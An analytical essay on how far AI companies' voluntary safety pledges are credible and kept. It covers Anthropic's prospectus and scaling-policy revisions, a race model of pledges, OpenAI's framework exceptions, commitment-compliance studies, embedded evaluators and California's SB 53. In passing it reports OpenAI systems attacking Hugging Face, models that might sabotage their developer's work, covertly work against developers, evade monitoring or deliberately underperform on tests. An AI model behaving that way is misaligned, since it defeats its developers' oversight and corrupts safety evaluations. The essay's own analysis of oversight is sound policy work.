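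Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also lists the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks. Mowshowitz's commentary on the filing has a section on the risk of lawsuits or regulation.

Such a warning is better evidence that the technology is dangerous than that the company is careful. Investors who were told about a risk will find it hard to sue for not being warned, and a careless company needs that protection at least as much as a careful one. The warning may even help to sell shares, because saying that a product could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. The British politician Darren Jones wrote in a letter that the debate ranged from fears about "the end of humanity" to claims of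 "marketing hype" before the companies' share sales, City AM reported.

Anthropic's statements to investors about its own restraint are more revealing. In Mowshowitz's reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. It also expects to lose to its rivals without "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. Investors should probably give the filing more weight than a reassuring essay, although a company selling shares has reasons to sound like a normal business.

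Anthropic wants safety-minded employees to believe that it would give up profit, and investors to believe that it would not give up too much. Both groups can read the prospectus, so it cannot easily tell them different things. This makes a public promise more believable than a private one.

Anthropic's legal form may be a costlier signal than any of its warnings. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. Founders who valued the mission would have more reason to accept a lower price than founders who cared only about money.

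It is less certain how much the structure restrains the company. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The directors' duty to balance several interests also gives them considerable discretion. Anthropic describes the structure as consistent with its commitment to safety but also lists it among the risks to investors.

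### A model of pledges between rivals

Competitors use a pledge differently from customers or investors. If one developer slows down to take precautions, its rivals can do the same or use the time to overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two players each do better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In June 2026, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

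*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a race between two developers for a large prize, such as market dominance. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which require money and time, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish takes the prize, and the two split it if they finish together. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

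In the paper's main example, precautions cost 1 per round. The market pays 4 per round, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. The prize is 10,000. A safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it, and an unsafe one moves 1.5 times as fast. If skipping precautions brings a 50 percent chance of disaster, the average payoffs per round to the developer named on the left are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
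|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Two safe developers each receive half the prize, or 50 per round, plus 2 from the market, minus 1 for precautions. An unsafe developer with a safe rival gets the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, worth 150 per round, plus 2.4 from the market. The chance of disaster halves that total to 76.2. A developer gets more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, but if both skip them, each gets 38.5 instead of the 51 each would get if both were safe.

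This conflict exists only in a middle range of risk, which with these numbers is a chance of disaster between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, both developers do better when both skip precautions. Above it, developers come to prefer safety without outside pressure.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make pledges. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, and making one carries a small cost. Five strategies compete:

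| Strategy | Pledges? | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Takes precautions if the rival also pledges, otherwise skips them; never punishes |
| AS-out | No | Always takes precautions |
| AU-in | Yes | Always skips precautions, even after pledging |
| AU-out | No | Skips precautions openly |
| PS | Yes | Acts like AS-in, but punishes a rival that breaks a mutual pledge |

Punishment slows the offender down. In the main example, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer, and the punisher also loses some speed. In a second version, an outside institution such as the European Union does the punishing, so the model no longer includes the PS strategy. Nobody punishes a developer that refused to pledge.

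The calculation follows 100 developers who tend to copy the highest-earning strategies and occasionally try another at random. When the risk is low, most skip precautions openly. PS becomes the most common strategy in the lower part of the middle range. At higher risks, most developers take precautions without pledging. PS does well in the middle range because developers using it take precautions only when their partner has also pledged, so openly unsafe rivals cannot take advantage of them, and because developers who pledge and then skip precautions lose speed.

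The paper compares this with a system that punishes all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer had pledged. If punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher, that system suppresses risk-taking even where the developers would all gain from it. If punishing harms the punisher too much, unsafe conduct remains common in the middle range. Pledges reduce both problems, and the version with an outside institution gives similar results. But some cheats survive when punishment is inefficient.

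Developers in the model can refuse a pledge, but they risk a penalty if they break one. Han and colleagues compare such a pledge to a "binding signal". Most AI companies' promises carry no such penalty, so the paper's favourable results do not apply to them. The paper is better evidence for letting companies choose whether to sign an enforceable pledge.

The model also leaves out the people whom AI might harm. It assumes a disaster wipes out only the reckless developer's winnings, so "collectively preferred" means preferred by the developers. If an accident could kill bystanders, skipping precautions might be a terrible choice for society even at a 5 percent risk, which is well inside the range where the developers in the model collectively prefer it.

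In the model, cheating is easy to detect, but real companies can see little of their competitors' training runs. An AI company also cannot simply slow a rival down. If it catches the rival cheating, it can return to full speed, but that makes the race faster. The paper suggests damaging the cheat's public reputation, which would work only if customers, staff or investors cared enough. It studies pledges between pairs of developers and leaves agreements among many developers, where free-riding is a greater danger, to later research.

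Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine maker can earn money from its product only after the authorities approve it, while an AI developer can usually release a model and start earning without waiting for approval. The US government's block on two Anthropic models in June 2026 was an exception.

### Altman, Brockman and Kaplan on limits to capability

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November he proposed that companies slow down together by adopting common limits on their models, based partly on a measure called pretraining loss. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

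Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model is trained on tasks such as programming and receives rewards for good results.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued for shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind, and pointed out that OpenAI had paused some of its work in September "at a real competitive cost".

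*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal left open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that crossed it. A blunter comment by the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), which borrows the essay's title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little unfair, since this is an opening offer and the companies would have to agree on the details together. But if they all signed it as it stood, the agreement would be close to the unchecked pledge that lowers everyone's payoff by 2. In the race model, a company that signed and then cheated would get a payoff of 76.2 and leave an honest rival with 0.6, before the small deduction for pledging.

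#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

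Kaplan's objection about gaming bears most directly on whether rivals could trust one another. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, and it would give up almost nothing by doing so. A careless company could then appear to respect the limit as easily as a careful one. Companies also measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so their numbers cannot be compared directly. A common set of test texts and an outside examiner would solve the problem of units, but might not stop a company from training its model to do badly on the test.

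Another drawback of limiting pretraining is that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

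An imperfect limit on pretraining might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable models with equally good pretraining and found that their capabilities grew about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' private models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, and it would do less if companies moved their effort to the second stage of training.

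Kaplan would add other measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company might game these too, for instance by having a model deliberately do badly on a test. Kaplan's proposal to place outside auditors inside the companies is at least as important as the choice of measures, because auditors could make cheating harder.

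#### What the companies gave up

OpenAI and Anthropic published data as well as exchanging proposals. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's acknowledgement that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve. This resembles the conditional cooperation that does well in the race model, though it concerned information rather than speed, and a company can share its figures without slowing down. Publication had a real downside, but it could also impress investors.

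Anthropic showed restraint more directly. A few hours before the Altman and Brockman essay appeared, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A six-week delay is a significant setback in a close race if the company could otherwise have started on time. Rivals cannot easily tell whether it could have, or whether it will wait the full 14 days.

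## How pledges weaken, and how well they have been kept

A company can weaken a safety pledge without openly breaking it. If the wording is vague, the company can argue that it complied, and if it also judges its own compliance, nobody else can settle the argument. It may have reserved the right to do less if a rival does, and it can usually rewrite the whole pledge. The safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI contain examples of all four.

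### Vague thresholds and in-house judges

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

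OpenAI decides case by case how well each safeguard must perform, so a reader of its framework cannot tell whether a filter that fails once in 200 attempts would be good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the evidence suffices, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new text clearly better than the old one but complained that it set no required level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment".

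Anthropic found its own thresholds hard to apply. In a post about its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.

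Vague thresholds can lead a company to take more precautions. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

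Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust that elects most of its members must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks rivals already pose. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

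In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic published a list of its shortfalls. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders would have struggled to discover them, so the company deserves credit for disclosing them. But it responded partly by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

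Anthropic published eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. Some changes made it stricter. Version 3.2, for example, let the trust ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Other changes made the policy easier to comply with. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards into effect for the first time, including better protection against the theft of model weights. In the same month it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a foreign state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met the standard on time without the change.

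### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The policy's first version contained Anthropic's best-known promise, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The promise covered releasing models as well as developing them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's second version, in October 2024, kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

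Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) replaced the promise to pause with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second recommends what the whole industry should do, and Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap with targets on which it will publicly grade itself, but described the targets as "not hard commitments".

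In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay under conditions that depend on its competitors. The promise applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes it no longer has that lead. If every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

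Neither condition covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. For example, a rival may have good safety measures that Anthropic can't see, and Anthropic would then have to use its best guess to decide whether the promise applied.

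The company defended the change partly by arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic also argued that no single company could provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. It cited a security standard from the research institute RAND, designed to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers meeting the standard "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it was needed, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions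 to avoid slowing development* includes a remark to *TIME* in which one executive doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Retreating openly was more honest, and it came with a new requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In these reports the company must say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky.

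Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. He also asks why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic would not.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on how much weight its right to revise the policy deserves. The company says it always intended the policy to change, and it rewrote the text before any model had triggered a pause. But the original clause mattered mainly when safety work fell behind and competitors pressed on. People who joined or praised the company because of that clause had reason to expect it to hold then, although the 2024 version had already weakened it with an exception for careless rivals. Maxwell and colleagues' condition for a useful pledge was that the company could not reverse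 it, and Anthropic reversed this one when keeping it began to look burdensome.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Its decision in November to delay its next model by at least six weeks shows that dropping the clause did not rule out slowing down. But it now decides case by case, so neither its rivals nor its recruits can predict when it will pause.

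### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's framework keeps its requirements in place but, like Anthropic's 2024 policy, lets the company lower them in response to a competitor. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stricter.

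| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When does a rival's conduct matter? | When the rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | When Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one relevant rival lacks strong safeguards |
| What may the company do? | Lower its safeguards for that capability | Go ahead without meeting its recommendations for the industry |
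| What limits remain? | Safeguards stricter than the rival's, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | The company's own plans, and approval by the board and trust if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| What must it publish? | The fact that it made the change, and evidence that it is still stricter | A report on the remaining risk, the benefits and how its precautions compare with rivals' |

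OpenAI justifies the clause by saying that a dangerous release by another developer raises the risk everyone already faces and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If a rival's chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, ChatGPT's refusal protects fewer people. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post introducing the new version, presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

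Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The conditions are looser than they first appear. Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a rival releases a model whose safeguards score 2. OpenAI could then drop to 3 and still be stricter than the rival. The condition on overall risk may not prevent this, because the more harm the rival's model already makes possible, the less a second weakly protected model adds. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

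The public announcement is the most useful of the conditions, since OpenAI would at least breach the framework if it weakened its commitments without telling the public. But rivals' conduct can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the exception. When the advisory group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them.

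The 2025 revision also removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, from the capabilities the framework covers. OpenAI said that the problem needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. It continued to ban political manipulation in its rules for users.

When OpenAI wrote this version, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August 2026 the company was working on a rewrite because a model called Astra was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattack. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, and linked to the framework of April 2025. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still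 "working on a framework to codify these practices". The expected update had apparently not been published before Astra reached the threshold.

OpenAI's conduct changed faster than its written rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Its new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin. However, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

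### How the White House signatories scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most thorough measurement of whether companies kept their promises. It scores sixteen companies on the eight White House commitments of 2023: the fifteen that signed that year and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions about whether the company has cybersecurity practices for weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They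 agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. These top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. The other ten companies averaged about 41 percent, and Apple came last with 13.

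The gap may reflect differences between the companies rather than membership in the forum. The forum's six members are the largest developers of frontier models, and all of them signed in the first round. The White House wrote the commitments with such companies in mind. Some later signatories mostly use other companies' models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights has little to do with their business. The forum's published guidance on meeting such commitments may still have helped its members a little.

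Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and no company earned all three. The body of the paper gives the average as 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent matches the individual scores.

#### Silence and inaction

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have acted without disclosing it publicly. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly.

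Secrecy is a plausible explanation for some of the low scores on weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. It cannot easily justify complete silence, since for each of the three questions at least one company had answered publicly. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which averaged 34 percent, with eight companies scoring zero. A company with such a scheme would want to advertise it, because outsiders won't respond to a reward they haven't heard of, so a zero here probably means that the scheme did not exist.

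High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-made pictures and sound, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

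The study cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but they would probably have done so without the White House commitments, since such reporting is also good marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months, for example.

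### Follow-through on the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. A company that had not published one by then broke the commitment, whatever it was doing in private.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, by METR's count. Mistral AI, Zhipu and Samsung were among those that had not. The published frameworks left out some of what the companies had promised. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. Nine included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development. Only six had both kinds of condition: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates.

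Fewer than a third of the signatories had set conditions for halting both activities, the most demanding part of the Seoul text. METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the general promise to halt and the exception for careless rivals. The February 2026 version requires Anthropic to halt only in the competitive situations that its appendix describes.

### What happened in the chemical industry

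Counts of published documents cannot show whether anyone is safer. Researchers have tested this more directly in the chemical industry, where American factories must report their toxic releases. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American trade association for chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care. The programme required members to accept principles and codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years, it did not require outside audits or impose real penalties on members that did badly.

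King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the members' releases with those of other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. Members did not improve faster than non-members after the programme began, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult without explicit sanctions, because some companies will use membership as cover.

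Members of the AI industry's association scored best in the White House study, which seems to contradict King and Lenox's findings. But the study measured what companies disclosed, while King and Lenox measured factory emissions. A heavy polluter might have scored very well on its published policies. No equivalent of the emissions data exists for frontier AI, where the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened. The nearest substitute is to let outsiders watch how the companies work.

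### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so even if the others did not. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI that month, after details emerged of how OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face.

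Outsiders had mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and some risks depend on whether the company monitors its models properly, which nobody can learn from the model alone.

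#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

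The team's first report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, came out on 5 November. The evaluators wrote in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they had been free to share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

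The report led some people in the field to worry about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. It appeared ten days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, an awkward moment for such a discussion, so the arrangement can evidently produce publications the company might have preferred to avoid. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, since they cannot see most of the evidence behind it. Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

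A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. In Gyges's view, METR had too few staff, had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and lacked independence. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify a team with such ties from auditing Anthropic.

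The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. The criticism of its independence is weaker as an argument against having evaluators at all, because few people understand frontier models well enough to examine them, and many of those people know one another. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but doesn't rule out friendships between evaluators and staff.

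#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other outside organisations, each with a separate task. Apollo Research studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, Transluce builds tools for examining them, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

| Assessor | Task | Scope |
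|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a second assessment of its monitoring planned |
| Transluce | Review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
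| Goodfire | Examine models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

These are serious investigations. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and has access to saved versions of the model from different points in training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the agreement. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to give its findings to the public as well as to the company.

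The access is much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage an employee with a complaint. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

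The publication rules are more generous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo described. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

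Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as a way of keeping September's White House accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and did not mention what Altman had promised on 12 September. OpenAI may well have kept the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge. "Employee-like" was vague enough to dispute, but it would be unusual for an employee to be allowed to speak only to approved colleagues and be unable to read the company's messages.

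Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release. Apollo's assignment lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and OpenAI must agree to any further access.

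## When the law requires a company to keep its published promises

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it illegal for a large AI developer to depart from its published safety framework. The state's attorney general can ask a court to fine a developer that does so, whereas an outside evaluator can tell the public about the breach but cannot fine the company. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that SB 53 would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

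The California legislature based the law on what companies were already doing. In its opening findings (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), it credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. The result was close to what a company would have wanted if it had published a framework in 2023 in the hope of shaping a later law.

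### The companies and risks that SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

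Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer that trains more efficiently could build one of the most capable models and stay under the threshold, while a less efficient rival could exceed it with a weaker model. The revenue test also leaves out start-ups with huge investments but few sales. They must still publish a short report with each new frontier model and report serious incidents, but they do not need a framework.

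The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
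- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, because the harm does not come from a single incident of one of these kinds.

### How a published sentence becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of model weights, and the risks of models that only the company's own staff use. But the law does not set a level of safety that the approach must reach.

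Suppose a company writes in its framework that it will test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons and add extra filters before releasing any model that scores above 60 percent. SB 53 requires neither the test nor the threshold. But once the commitment is in the framework, the company breaks the law if it releases a model that scored 70 percent without adding the filters, even if nobody is harmed. The same conduct might have been lawful if the company had written only that it "considers biological risks before release".

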